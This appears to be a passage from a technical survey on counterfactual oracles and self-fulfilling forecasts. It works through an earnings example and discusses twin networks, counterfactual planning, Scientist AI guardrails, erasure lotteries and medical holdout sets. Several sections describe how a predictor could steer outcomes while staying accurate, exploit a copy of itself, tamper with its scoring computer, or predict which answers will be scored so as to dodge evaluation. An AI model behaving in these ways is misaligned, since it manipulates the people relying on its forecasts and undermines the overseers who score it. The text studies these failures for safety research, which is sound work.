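The figure of 7.8 comes from treating the other firm's copy of our program as an independent forecaster whose forecast is fixed at 6. Our program would then be correct to answer 7.8, but the same program can't return 7.8 for us and 6 for the other firm on the same data. The figure would be right if the other firm had published its forecast of 6 last month using older data.

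The earlier pair of rival predictors also arrived at 10.5, but they did so because they were separate programs and each had to predict the other. Here there is only one computation, and our predictor's answer reaches investors even though nobody reads it on our screen.

This undermines the safety argument for the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on the condition E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every answer o, which means that expected earnings in an erasure don't depend on the predictor's answer. This condition is false when a copy is in use.

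The danger is clearer for the earlier event, where 0.5 is the only self-consistent forecast but announcing 1 scores better. A predictor that treats the copy's answer as fixed has no reason to move from 0.5, but one that accounts for the copy giving the same answer can score better by answering 1. The reasoning that helps two programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma also lets this predictor influence the outcome during an erasure.

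Randomizing our copy's output wouldn't reveal this. Suppose both firms normally publish 6 and investors follow the average of the two figures. If our firm publishes a random 9 instead, the average is 7.5 and earnings rise from 7.8 to 8.7. If the program itself had returned 9, both firms would have published 9 and earnings would have risen to 9.6, twice the increase in the experiment.

One lottery that hides both answers restores earnings to 6, but it doesn't create a world in which the program returns nothing. Suppose the company's stock-control software uses the same program to decide how much to order. Hiding the forecasts from investors leaves that software working, but a program that returned nothing would leave the warehouse short of stock and might reduce earnings to 5. Switching off every machine that runs the program would have the same practical result without contradicting any mathematics.

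### Readers who can work out the erased answer

An investor with the program and its data can simply run it again. Leaving the operator's own machine idle doesn't prevent this.

Suppose that a share r of investors do so, that every investor contributes equally to earnings, and that the rest behave as if there were no forecast. The program's correct answer is then

a = (1 − r) × 6 + r × (4.2 + 0.6a), or a = (6 − 1.8r) / (1 − 0.6r).

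If a tenth of investors can rerun the program, the answer is 6.19. It is 7.29 if half can, 9.52 if nine tenths can and 10.5 if all can. In this example, the bias is small when few investors have access, but it grows faster as access spreads.

The exact figure isn't necessary if the estimates are correct on average. The company's average earnings are then the same as they would be with the exact figure, because earnings rise linearly with the forecast. If the relationship were nonlinear, the errors in the estimates would affect average earnings.

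Investors might also use the last published forecast whenever a new one is missing. A predictor with information about this habit accounts for it, and each forecast it publishes becomes the investors' guess if the next one is erased. Over successive quarters the forecasts rise towards 10.5, as they did under repeated revision. This requires no logical counterfactual, because each guess is a forecast that has already been published.

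Confidential data offers some protection. If the program uses the company's private order book, outsiders can run it only on public data, which is a different calculation. If that calculation gives 7 and they all follow it, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.4. This differs from 6, but the predictor can't change it by answering differently, as long as the outsiders' 7 doesn't depend on the confidential answer.

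### Which designs need an impossible supposition

A counterfactual oracle normally doesn't have to suppose that its deterministic program gave a different answer. It can compare forecasts of 6 and 9 using only the probabilities of different earnings in a quarter when its forecast is erased. If the company would certainly earn 6 in such a quarter, the squared errors are 0 and 9, and calculating them doesn't require supposing that the program returned 9. Armstrong's sequence predictor also avoids the supposition, because it only predicts what follows an erasure marker. The supposition is also unnecessary if the message is replaced with a simple stand-in forecast, or if a lottery decides when the machine is left idle.

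Copies and reruns complicate this, because earnings in an erased quarter then depend on what the program returns. A system trained on those quarters could still learn to answer 10.5 from the accounts alone. But a system that reasons about which answer is best would have to work out what the company would earn if the system's program returned something else.

If a predictor's answers are normally read and it chooses among forecasts by their consequences, it constantly has to work out what would happen if it answered differently. When it forecasts a company's earnings, its designers can avoid some of the difficulty by giving it a formula for how earnings depend on the released forecast and treating that forecast as an intervention. If another firm uses a copy of the predictor, the formula must also specify whether the copy's forecast changes too.

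The commenter's proposal that every predictor's readable answer is blank may mean only that no forecast reaches a reader, which is a possible event and needs no special logic. It may instead mean that the programs themselves return blanks, which requires a theory of logical counterfactuals that nobody has.

An operator who wants the 6 should therefore ask about what reaches readers, and make the lottery cover every way the program's answer could reach them. This is feasible if one firm keeps the program on its own servers. If anyone can download the program and the data are public, the operator can't erase the answer, because any investor can compute it.

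## Formal designs that specify the no-influence world or do without it

An operator who wants the company's 6 has to specify which messages are blank and what everything else does meanwhile. Some researchers have done this with causal diagrams. Others prefer to forecast the world in which people read the answer, although their designs still compare it with a world in which nobody does.

### A second company that nobody forecasts

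*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* introduces counterfactual worlds with a game of dice. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers. In a second version of the game, the red die has a six on every side. If the green die lands the same way in both games, the second score is higher unless the ordinary red die lands on six, so it beats the first with probability 5/6. If the player threw the green die again for the second game, the probability would be 20/27, or about 74%.

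A twin network, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl described in 1994, is a causal diagram with two copies of the world. The copies share their background variables, as the two games share the green die, and differ only because of an intervention in one of them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* uses a twin network to represent the counterfactual oracle. For the company, with o as the published answer and U as everything else that affects earnings, it looks like this:

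Actual company: F = 4.2 + 0.6o + U

Twin company: F′ = 6 + U

Reward: −(F′ − o)²

Investors in the actual company read o, while investors in the twin see a blank page. The reward compares o with the twin's earnings, so the best answer is 6 plus whatever the predictor can work out about U in advance. If it can tell that a warm summer will add 0.3, it should answer 6.3.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) provides a test for such diagrams. The test first removes links that carry no useful information. A system can then have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from that variable to the system's reward. No such path leads from F, so the predictor gains nothing by changing the actual company's earnings. A path does lead from F′, and the predictor would score better if F′ were easier to predict, but its answer has no effect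 on F′. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) introduced a test of whether a system can influence its reward through a given variable, so the system must be able to affect the variable, and the variable must affect the reward.

These tests depend on the diagram being right. If another firm publishes the output of a copy of the program, the program's answer affects F′, and the tests will miss that effect unless the designer has drawn an arrow for it.

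The twin company also has no accounts, so its earnings have to be determined some other way. The erasure lottery does this by occasionally making the actual company behave like the twin. A designer who trusts the equations could instead use them to calculate the twin's earnings, F′, every quarter. If the company published 6 and earned 8.1, then U was 0.3 and the twin earned 6.3.

That calculation needs the correct equations. Suppose the designer thinks each unit of forecast adds 0.5 to earnings, but it adds 0.6. The calculation then puts the extra 0.1o into U, and the twin appears to earn 6 + U + 0.1o. The predictor's answer affects its score again, and its best answer rises to 6 / 0.9, or about 6.67. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* notes that researchers can calculate bounds when the data and assumptions don't determine a counterfactual. If the designer knew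 only that the effect was between 0.5 and 0.7, the twin's earnings in that quarter would be between 5.7 and 6.9.

The twin network holds fixed everything that reading the forecast doesn't affect, including the predictor's existence and the investors' question. The designer has to supply the twin's earnings equation and decide which variables the forecast can affect.

### Blanking the screen only in the system's plans

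Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a counterfactual oracle that never hides an answer from anyone. It works in four steps:

1. The system learns from past records how the world changes after people see something on its screen.
2. It builds a "planning world" that starts out like the present, except that the screen stays blank whichever answer the system chooses.
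3. It compares each possible answer with what the learned model predicts for the planning world, and picks the answer that fits best.
4. It displays that answer on the real screen, where people read it.

If the learned model is accurate, the system predicts earnings of 6 in the planning world and displays 6. The actual company then earns 7.8, but this does not affect the system's choice of answer, because it scored its answers only against the planning world.

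Holtman distinguishes between using a diagram as a theory and using it as a specification. If a player throws two ones and records a score of 12, the diagram is wrong if it is a theory of the game, but the player has made a mistake if it specifies the rules. The planning world is a specification of what the system should calculate, so it needs no ranking of possible worlds and no explanation of why the screen went blank. This is a good answer to the complaint that the no-influence world has no definite description, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is true of the company.

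The system needs a prediction for a blank screen but, as Holtman points out, its records contain no blank screens. Suppose every forecast in the company's records was between 5 and 11. One learned model stores a blank as a zero and predicts earnings of 4.2. Another replaces a blank with the average past forecast of 8 and predicts earnings of 9. Both models fit the records perfectly and disagree only about a case that has never occurred.

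Holtman suggests using cases where people received an answer to a different question, since investors learn as little about the company from an answer about the price of copper as from a blank screen. This could work if investors' choice of question was unrelated to the state of the business. If they asked about copper mainly when the company was doing badly, its average earnings in those quarters might be 5. The original counterfactual oracle erases answers at random, which Holtman describes as a kind of exploration, and these erasures would supply the missing cases.

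A planning world has a practical advantage over a lottery. If the system's model lists the objects in the world individually, the designer can edit the list. Holtman's examples include adding an imaginary barrier around the computer or giving the imaginary humans powerful weapons. A designer could also blank the screens of all the company's rival forecasters in the planning world, which a real lottery could do only with the rivals' cooperation. But the records would contain even less evidence about such a world.

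The planning world starts from the present and keeps the learned causal rules, and only the screen is different. The designer chooses what else to edit and how the model should represent a blank screen.

### Scientist AI: from a supposition to an intervention

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lets users specify the no-influence world in the question they ask. They can suppose that the system's output is deleted at once, that a fixed safeguard follows the output, that the system does not exist, or that it does not affect the rest of the world. The paper treats these as versions of one idea, but they can give different answers. In the company example, the answer is 6 if the output is deleted, but 7.8 if the system does not exist and people would build one replacement.

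The supposition also acts as evidence, because the system reports conditional probabilities. In the power-cut example, the system would therefore backtrack and output 3.6.

The same paper also proposes a guardrail, a check that can reject questions and answers. The paper suggests rejecting questions whose premise is extremely unlikely, because such premises leave room for arbitrary answers. If people read practically every forecast, "nobody read this one" is an extremely unlikely premise, so the guardrail could reject the question. Actually erasing an occasional forecast before anyone reads it would make that premise more likely.

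The 2026 version of Scientist AI, by Bengio and colleagues, treats the release of an answer as an intervention. Each released answer is a variable in the causal model, and setting that variable can change the system's estimates of future events but not of past ones. Suppose the predictor normally forecasts 9 only when the company's order book is full enough to add 1 to its earnings. Someone who sees a 9 can infer that the order book is full and should expect earnings of 4.2 + 0.6 × 9 + 1 = 10.6. Under the intervention, the estimate is 4.2 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.6, because releasing a forecast of 9 doesn't fill the order book.

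Without this rule, a system that read its own forecast as evidence would become more confident in it without justification. Heitzig traces the remedy to a training method that Ortega and colleagues introduced in 2021 to stop sequence-prediction models from treating their own outputs as evidence about the world. The rule also deals with the power cut, because setting the released answer to a blank does not affect the power supply, so the company earns about 6 instead of 3.6.

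However, the 2026 design doesn't normally forecast a world in which the answer goes unread. It requires a released prediction q to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q)),

where Q is the system's estimate of the probability of the event y in the context x. In other words, the system must still agree with its prediction after allowing for the effects of releasing it. For the company, applying the same condition to expected earnings gives 10.5. The 2025 supposition of deletion gave 6, so the two versions of Scientist AI would publish very different forecasts.

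Bengio and colleagues keep this condition out of the training target, which is a single probability determined by the data and the system's prior assumptions. The condition applies only when separate code, called the Scaffold, chooses what to release. If several predictions satisfy it, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit, auditable criteria, which may include a lower predicted risk of harm. Under that criterion, the newspaper would forecast a 10% chance of a bank run rather than 60% or 90%. If no prediction satisfies the condition, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

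A training target can be unique without describing the case in which nobody reads the answer. The system's plain estimate Q(y | x) doesn't specify what gets released, so it averages over the possibilities. If the system assigned equal probability to a blank and a published 10.5, its plain estimate of the company's earnings would be 8.25. As formally defined, the guarded system releases this plain estimate, but the definition of harm uses the self-consistent estimate. An engineer building the system would have to choose between them.

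### Predictions that steer without ever being wrong

The earlier designs removed the incentive to influence the world by scoring answers in a world where nobody reads them. The 2026 design instead requires that training never reward a predictor for the consequences of releasing its predictions.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a marker that moves left or right along a number line. A predictor announces the probability that the next step will be to the right. If that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, the marker moves right with the announced probability, so every announcement in this range is correct. The predictor could announce 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. All its predictions would be correct, and the marker would stay near 5.

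Their remedy is a symmetry condition called consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely apart from the system's influence, swapping them must not change how the system treats them. For the marker, the announced chance of a step right from −3 must equal the announced chance of a step left from 3. The predictor that steers towards 5 violates this condition because it gives a step right from −3 a probability of 3/4 and a step left from 3 a probability of 1/4.

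A predictor that always steers towards 0 satisfies the symmetry condition, because its behaviour on one side mirrors its behaviour on the other. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also require symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will make lopsided mistakes. They say even this would be hard to verify from outside. The condition avoids defining a world in which nobody reads the prediction, but it protects only against steering that breaks the symmetry.

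### What happens when the system withholds a forecast

The 2026 design still needs a no-influence world to decide whether an answer is safe to release. Its guardrail returns "noprediction" when releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. It measures the risk with and without the release in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and ignores decreases.

Suppose releasing a forecast would raise the chance of a bank run from 10% to 20%. The log-odds would rise by 0.81, from −2.20 to −1.39, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the forecast. Now suppose depositors would find a missing forecast alarming, so withholding it would give an 18% chance of a run. Releasing it would then raise the log-odds by only 0.13, so the guardrail would release it.

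That may be the right decision for an operator who can only publish or refuse. But the guardrail no longer takes into account the 10% chance of a run if nobody had expected a forecast, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to offer the service. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option and say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis.

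The design uses two baselines. In the test for a single answer, the system withholds that answer and treats every other question as usual. In the test for the system as a whole, it withholds every answer. Both tests are necessary. Suppose either of two forecasts is enough to raise the chance of a run from 10% to 20%. Withholding one makes no difference while the other is public, so each forecast passes the first test with an increase of zero. The second test compares releasing both with releasing neither, which gives an increase of 0.81 in log-odds.

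Small increases can also accumulate. Ten forecasts that each added 0.1 to the log-odds would all stay below a threshold of 0.2, but together they would raise the chance of a run from 10% to about 23%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that releases that are acceptable individually could together create an unacceptable risk, and they treat a limit on the total as a separate condition that somebody must check.

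The all-withheld baseline is also the harder of the two to define. If a system refused every question for a year, people would notice and turn to other forecasters. The designer has to choose the harm, the thresholds and the wording of a refusal, and also decide whether the baseline includes those other forecasters.

### A range instead of a number

Heitzig agrees with the 2026 design that a predictor should forecast what will happen once people have read its answer. He objects that an answer that assumes nobody will read it has a false premise for anyone who does. He was replying to the proposal to ask only counterfactual questions, which he attributes to Bengio's group in 2024 and to Fornasiere and colleagues in 2026.

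In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved that a self-consistent forecast exists. Both proofs use Brouwer's theorem, which generalizes the argument about an unbroken curve crossing the diagonal. In 1961 the economist John Muth used self-consistency to describe rational expectations. When there are several self-consistent forecasts, Brouwer's theorem gives no way to choose between them, and Heitzig doesn't want the AI to choose either.

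His solution is to report a set of values. If the only requirement were that the actual outcome fall inside the set once the set is public, the system would still have to choose between sets. For the start-up whose self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the set containing only 0.1 would qualify, and so would the set containing only 0.9. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 would also qualify, but it gives no information about the outcome.

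Heitzig therefore also requires the set to contain exactly the outcomes that can result when readers take any part of it seriously and ignore the rest, or learn nothing from it. Another theorem, by Knaster and Tarski, guarantees that a smallest such set exists, even if people's reactions aren't continuous. The system reports this smallest set, so it doesn't choose among possible reports.

For the company, the calculation starts with the 6 it earns when investors receive no information, and then follows the sequence of published revisions through 7.8 and 8.88 towards 10.5. If the answer has to be an unbroken range, the smallest suitable one is 6 to 10.5. It holds up however investors read it:

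| How investors take "6 to 10.5" | Company earns |
|---|---|
| They learn nothing from it | 6 |
| They go by the lowest figure | 7.8 |
| They go by the midpoint, 8.25 | 9.15 |
| They go by the highest figure | 10.5 |

The sequence never quite reaches 10.5 unless the system rounds the upper end up to the next half at each step. The upper end then goes from 6 to 8, 9, 10 and 10.5, and stops there.

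The bottom of this range is the unread-world answer that Heitzig set out to avoid. Once investors take any figure from the range, the company earns at least 7.8. No response produces the figures between 6 and 7.8, which are included only because the range can't have a gap. A reader who believes the range could reasonably rule out everything below 7.8.

The starting point also depends on how people interpret a refusal. If investors read it as a warning and the company earned 5.4, the range would start there instead. An error in the starting point affects only one end of the company's range, because the company has only one self-consistent forecast. The error can have a larger effect when there are several. Suppose the start-up's investors react to a range much as they would to the figures in it. If the start-up would succeed with probability 0.79 without a forecast, the answer is 0.1 to 0.79.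 If it would succeed with probability 0.81, the answer is 0.81 to 0.9. These ranges don't overlap, although the baselines differ by only 0.02.

In Heitzig's version of the example, the baseline is 0.4 and a wide range unsettles the founder, which pulls the start-up's chances back towards 0.4. The smallest set then contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because repeated forecasting from a baseline of 0.4 never reaches them. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule that includes every self-consistent forecast, which gives 0.10 to 0.90. The designer, rather than the AI, now chooses between the two rules, and Heitzig calls this choice a real modelling decision.

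Readers who dislike uncertainty can cause problems for the company's range too. Suppose that each unit of width in the published range reduces earnings by c, and that investors go by the midpoint. The company then earns 9.15 − 4.5c. If c is above 0.7, earnings fall below 6, the lower end of the range, so the range has to widen to include them, which reduces earnings further. With c at 0.8, the lower end falls to 5.55, then to 5.06, and so on down to the lowest earnings the scale allows. Heitzig's simple rule, a range from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast, excludes this by assuming that the reaction to a range is always one that some figure within it would provoke.

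His method also needs an estimate of how people would react to answers the system has never published, and he leaves open how to obtain one.

### What an unread forecast can tell its reader

The forecast of 6 is useful even when its premise is false, because a reader can learn from it how much publicity adds to the company's earnings. Heitzig's objection also doesn't apply to readers whose beliefs don't affect the outcome. If an official reads the forecast, tells nobody and doesn't trade, the company still earns 6.

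The harder case is a reader who acts on the answer. Suppose a council asks how many accidents there will be on an icy road. There will be 10 if it does nothing and 2 if it spreads grit, and it spreads grit whenever the forecast is 5 or more. A forecast of 10 leads to 2 accidents and a forecast of 2 leads to 10, so no forecast matches the outcome it produces. The proofs from 1954 don't apply because the council's response jumps at 5.

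The 2026 Scientist AI design falls back on releasing the forecast that comes closest to being self-consistent. That forecast is 5, which leads the council to spread grit and is then wrong by 3. Heitzig's method gives a range of 2 to 10, which is correct whatever the council does but doesn't help it decide what to do. A counterfactual oracle gives 10. The council then spreads grit and there are 2 accidents, so the forecast is wrong. It is still more useful than the range, because it shows what would happen if the council did nothing.

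Two forecasts would be even better, one of 10 accidents without grit and one of 2 with it. Both treat the council's action as an intervention, so the council can compare its options. The unread-world answer is useful here because it happens to be the forecast without grit. If the council already spread grit every night regardless of the forecast, the unread-world answer would be 2, and the council would learn nothing about the grit's effect.

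Unlike the council, an ordinary investor can decide only what to do with her own money, not how everyone else will react to a published forecast. After a public forecast of 6, she should therefore expect the company to earn 7.8.

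## Learning theory: unread answers that are rare or never occur

A council that grits a road only some of the time can count the accidents with and without grit. An operator who publishes nearly every forecast has very few quarters in which the forecast was withheld. The number of these quarters a predictor needs depends on what it has to learn from them and on how the operator chooses them.

### Training on a random sample of hidden answers

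In ordinary machine learning, people collect and label examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes two problems with this in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The examples become less relevant as the world changes, and the system may rely on a pattern that holds only in the examples. He proposes continuing to label a random sample of the cases the system handles after deployment, and continuing to train it on them. The sample is chosen after the system has answered, so any case could become a training case.

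In Wei Dai's account of the counterfactual oracle, an erasure likewise means only that the question was picked by lottery for training. Whoever supplies the correct answer must not have seen the system's answer, and the system must never stop learning.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let X be everything the system knows when it answers, and let F₀ be what the company would earn if nobody read the answer. If the draw is independent of both, then

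P(X, F₀ | erased) = P(X, F₀ | published).

Erased and published quarters therefore differ only in whether the answer was hidden and in the effects of hiding it. The system's average error in erased quarters is an unbiased estimate of the average error it would have made in the published quarters if the lottery had hidden those answers too. It does not measure the error when answers are published, and a published 6 is still 1.8 too low.

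The system must also be unable to predict the draw. If the operator erased every answer given on a Friday, a system could answer 6 on Fridays and anything on other days without losing points. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographically secure random numbers to prevent this, and he expects simpler precautions to be enough in most cases. But a system that could work out the next output of a simple random number generator would again know which answers will be erased.

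### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns averages, so rare failures can go undetected. If a share b of the system's answers is unacceptable, the chance that k scored answers include none of them is (1 − b)ᵏ. With 50 scored answers and b at 5.8%, that chance is 5%. An operator who has seen 50 good answers in a row can therefore rule out only failure rates above 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence level, which still allows up to 2,900 bad answers in 50,000.

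The mix of questions can also change. Continued learning lets the system adjust eventually, but Wei Dai warns that until then it might perform very badly, possibly in a harmful way. If the lottery selects one answer in a thousand for scoring, the adjustment could take a long time.

Erasing a forecast stops only that quarter's forecast from affecting the company. Forecasts published in earlier quarters have already affected it, and some could make the next erased quarter easier to predict. Commenters on Wei Dai's post disagreed about whether training would encourage such forecasts. One described an algorithm that scrambles all of a model's internal settings after a failure and leaves them unchanged after a success. If it runs long enough, it will end up with a model whose behaviour leads to success on later questions too.

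Wei Dai replied that gradient descent, the standard training method, shouldn't have this effect, because each small adjustment reduces the error on the question just scored. Training would therefore steer a model away from sacrificing accuracy now to get an easier question later. Another commenter still found far-sighted models plausible, since they might be simpler or easier for training to find. The guarantee doesn't settle this disagreement about which models training tends to produce.

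More erasures wouldn't settle a related problem either. One model might try to minimize the actual gap between its answer and the company's earnings, while another tries to minimize the gap that the scoring computer records. They give the same answers until there is a chance to tamper with the computer. Wei Dai noticed that even the first model could reduce the gap by changing the company's earnings, if it found a way other than through its answer. Developers want a model that predicts as though it had no influence on earnings, whether or not it has any. He called this a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to converge on, and thought that telling such models apart might require looking inside them.

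### The arithmetic of rare erasures

Suppose the operator erases one answer in 1,000 and users ask 50,000 questions. About 50 answers receive a score. If 1% of the questions are about bank runs, that makes 500 questions and an average of 0.5 scored answers. The chance that the lottery scores none of them is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Users would have to ask roughly 3,000 questions about bank runs, or 300,000 questions in all, for a 95% chance that at least one answer about a bank run is scored. Most of the scored answers about bank runs would concern banks that had no run. If a run follows 1% of the time when nobody reads the forecast, the operator would score an answer about a bank that had a run once per 10 million questions on average.

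These numbers make the approach unworkable only if the system has to learn about each kind of question separately. Christiano thinks a sophisticated learner that also uses unlabelled data would need about as much data as one that uses no labels at all, so a shortage of labels wouldn't be the limiting factor.

A single erasure can also teach a lot to a system that has already narrowed down the possibilities. Suppose the system thinks a company's average earnings when the prediction is erased are equally likely to be 6 or 4.2, and that earnings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. If the company earns 6.2 in one quarter when the prediction is erased, the odds shift to about 2,750 to 1 in favour of 6. But a system that has learned how investors behave when a prediction is erased may still be wrong about how depositors behave.

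The operator can erase a larger share of the rare questions. Raising the erasure rate to 2% for questions about bank runs gives 10 scored answers on average instead of 0.5. The best answer stays the same, because the draw is still random within each kind of question. To estimate the average error over all questions, the operator should give each scored answer about a bank run a twentieth of the usual weight.

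The rate must depend only on facts that were settled before the system answered. If the operator were reluctant to erase alarming answers, for example, a predictor could lower its chance of being scored by giving an alarming answer. It could benefit from this if its score is minus the squared error, because going unscored is then better than getting a bad score.

### What hidden answers cost their users

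A user whose answer disappears goes without something they asked for. Medical statisticians have worked out how to weigh this kind of loss against the benefit of learning. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) is about scores that estimate a patient's risk of an illness. Doctors treat the patients with high scores, which prevents some illness, so a new score fitted to the results underestimates the risk.

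Their proposal is a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. These patients receive ordinary care, and their results show what the risk is when no score guides the doctor. If n of N patients are in the holdout set, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost of a patient with no score, and k₂(n) is the average cost of a patient whose score comes from n held-out patients. The second average falls as n grows.

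The operator of a predictor has a similar sum to do, at least if users want the unread-world figure. Suppose a missing answer costs its user 1, and errors in each published answer cost 5/n on average. For 50,000 questions, the costs are:

| Answers hidden | Share of all answers | Cost of missing answers | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 50 | 4,995 | 5,045 |
| 500 | 1% | 500 | 495 | 995 |
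| 5,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 45 | 5,045 |

The best number to hide is √(5 × 50,000) = 500, or 1% of the questions. With four times as many questions it would be 1,000, or 0.5%, so a larger service can hide a smaller share. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find the same square-root rule when the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. They also advise erring towards a larger holdout set. In this example, hiding 450 too many answers raises the total cost to 1,208, while hiding 450 too few raises it to 5,045.

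They illustrate the method with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Suppose doctors refit the risk score every five years for a population with about 400,000 pregnancies in that time. Two methods of calculation give optimal holdout sets of 10,271 and 13,313 women, or roughly 3% of the total. The expected numbers of cases are almost the same (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size hardly matters near the optimum. Part of the calculation uses synthetic data because the original patient records aren't public.

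The method assumes that doctors treat held-out patients, who have no scores, as they would if the score didn't affect their care. But a doctor who has learned from the score which signs are dangerous may apply that knowledge to held-out patients too. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having some doctors see only held-out patients. They also suggest giving held-out patients a score based on expert opinion, without telling doctors which patients these are. This second approach measures care under a simple substitute for the predictor, not care without a score.

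Some services can't let anyone go without an answer. In the formula, k₁ is then infinite, and the holdout set has to be empty.

### When the erasure rate is zero

For the company, the best answer is 6 whether the lottery erases one answer in a thousand or one in a billion. If it never erases an answer, E(F | E) becomes 0/0, and no answer gets a higher reward than any other.

In practice, when erasures are rare, a system may be unable to learn E(F | E) even though it is well defined. If the lottery erases one answer in a million, there is a 95% chance that it erases none of the first 50,000. E(F | E) is still exactly 6, but after those 50,000 answers the system has probably had no chance to learn it.

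A system that starts with prior probabilities can answer anyway. In their 2026 version of Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues define the prediction whenever the prior gives a positive probability to the condition together with the data, even if the condition has never occurred. Suppose the system gives equal prior probability to two theories, one with silent earnings of 6 and one with 4.2, and the theories agree about every published forecast. After any number of published quarters, it will still answer 5.1. That answer is definite, but the company's accounts have not helped the system choose between the theories.

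Without erasures, it is also hard to know which world a system has learned to predict. A system that predicts what will actually happen and one that predicts the unread world both answer 6 until people start reading the answers. Tests in which the developers keep every answer sealed therefore don't show which kind a system is, and neither do accounts from before the predictor existed.

A lottery that erases one answer in 1,000 would reveal the difference between the two systems. The system that predicts what will actually happen would then answer 10.49 and be wrong by about 4.5 in a quarter whose answer was erased. If the operator scores published answers instead, the system that says 6 does badly, so training would favour the wrong system.

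### Why published forecasts don't reveal their own effect

An operator who never erases anything still has records of what the company earned after each published forecast. If those records showed how much the forecasts added to earnings, perhaps the operator could subtract that amount.

The obstacle is that positivity fails when the same data always lead to the same forecast. Let x be the state of the company's order book and p the published forecast.

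Suppose that the company's earnings after a published forecast are 0.7x + 0.6p, so that x = 6 gives the familiar 4.2 + 0.6p. If the predictor always publishes p = x, the records show earnings of 1.3x. Many theories fit them perfectly, including these:

| Theory of earnings | Order book 6, forecast 6 | Order book 6, forecast 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7x + 0.6p | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 1.3x, with no effect of the forecast | 7.8 | 7.8 |
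| 0.3x + p | 7.8 | 10.8 |

More quarters of the same kind can't distinguish them. The general difficulty that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identified comes from rival theories like the one in the second row, which attributes the prediction's whole effect to the inputs. If the operator believed that theory and then published 9, it would underestimate earnings by 1.8. In their bounds, the extra squared error from this kind of mistake is proportional to the square of the prediction's effect and to the average squared difference between the old and new predictions.

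They give three conditions under which records can reveal the effect:

- The predictions contain some randomness. If the operator adds or subtracts 0.5 at random, an order book of 6 leads to earnings of 8.1 after a forecast of 6.5 and 7.5 after a forecast of 5.5. The difference of 0.6 is the effect of one unit of forecast. Small random changes support only conclusions about similar forecasts. For a lender, larger ones would mean setting applicants' interest rates at random, which regulation rules out.
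- The prediction is a more complicated function of the inputs than their direct effect is. Suppose the predictor publishes x + 0.1x², so that earnings are 1.3x + 0.06x². An analyst who knows that the order book's direct effect is a straight line can attribute the bend to the forecast and recover the 0.6. But earnings of x + 0.03x² + 0.3p would produce identical records, so the result depends entirely on that knowledge.
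- The prediction is a category, such as "strong" or "weak". If the label changes when the order book passes 5, companies just above and just below 5 are almost the same apart from their labels, and a jump in earnings there is the label's effect. Carrying the result to companies far from 5 requires that the order book and the label have separate effects that simply add up.

In simulations based on census income data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that using the old predictions as an extra input worsened the results when none of these three conditions held. Any one of them was enough to prevent this. All three require the operator to have recorded each prediction when it was made, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also stress in their survey.

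Even then, subtracting a correctly estimated 0.6p from the formula leaves 4.2, whereas the company earns 6 when no forecast is published. To learn that 6, the operator must also sometimes send out a blank page. The method for categories could help if the operator published forecasts only for companies with order books above 5, since it could then compare companies just above 5, which get forecasts, with those just below, which get blanks. But investors who knew the rule would take a blank as a sign of a weak order book.

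### Three substitutes for real erasures

The operator does not have to withhold an answer under either the suppositions in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* or counterfactual planning, but the system still has to learn from some source how people behave without one.

Accounts from before the predictor existed are the most obvious source of data on earnings without a published forecast. A developer can train the system on the earlier years of those accounts and test it on the later ones, which can show that it predicts how companies did without AI forecasts at that time. To apply the result today, the developer has to assume that companies without forecasts would still do the same. Suppose a company earned 5 before the predictor arrived and earns 7.8 now. If the business has grown by a fifth since then, it would earn 6 today without a published forecast, and publication adds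 1.8. If it has grown by two fifths, it would earn 7, and publication adds 0.8. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make the same point about medical scores. They say that inferring today's untreated risk from the original data would require knowing exactly how the risk has changed, and that the change is typically random.

As a second source, Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately create small, artificial opportunities for a prediction to affect its outcome, and add the results to the training data. For example, a developer might pay volunteers to trade an imaginary share, showing them a forecast in some rounds and nothing in others. The developer can check nearly everything, including what happens when volunteers see no forecast, by testing the system on rounds it hasn't seen. Accurate predictions on those rounds would be good evidence that the system has learned that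 publishing a forecast can change the outcome.

The artificial rounds would be weak evidence about the size of the effect in a real market. Volunteers playing for small sums might barely react to a forecast that would cause professional investors to move millions. The 2026 design requires every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, as the laws of physics apply both yesterday and tomorrow. The results from volunteers apply to investors if both follow the same mechanism, but the artificial rounds can't show that they do.

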